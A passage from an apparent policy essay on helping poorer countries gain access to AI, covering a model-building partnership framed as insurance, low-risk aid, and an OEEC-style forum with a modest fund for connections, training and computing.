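However, the partnership could be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier. It would leave its members with trained people, shared data and a model that no foreign government could withhold. Chinese open-weight models already provide much of this more cheaply, but their developers could stop releasing new ones, or Beijing could block their release. The partnership is therefore best justified as insurance, and its members should set its budget on that basis before they try to match American companies.

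### Small steps and a forum with money

Dennis and colleagues suggest three much less ambitious steps. The first is to fund low-risk help now, such as internet connections and AI tools for farming or health care. Donors could offer prizes, or promise in advance to buy a useful product if somebody develops it. They could also give technical help to governments that want to use these tools. This fits the lessons on grants and skills, and it could build some trust before anyone attempts a larger bargain.

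The market may spread access to AI without aid, since people in most countries can already use or download good models and prices keep falling. But prices can still be high for people in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that moderate use of an advanced model by a software developer cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Lower prices also don't help a village without an internet connection, so aid is better spent on internet cables than on subscriptions that will soon be cheap.

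The second step is a forum where countries could discuss what they want, what safeguards they would accept, and how leading states and companies could make their promises believable. The third is to give poorer countries a place in decisions about AI more generally. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven international AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

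They suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance or the series of AI summits as possible hosts. The UN includes nearly every country but often moves too slowly for AI. The summits have obtained specific safety commitments from companies and have included China, but they would need to include many more poor countries. The leading states might also attend either one without giving anything.

Such a forum might matter more if it had money to allocate, as the OEEC did. Governments sent capable officials to Paris and argued over the figures because there were billions of dollars to divide. An AI forum could start with a much smaller fund, perhaps $1 billion a year for connections, training and computing time, and let the recipients recommend who gets what. Several rich countries could provide this together, even if the leader refused to contribute.
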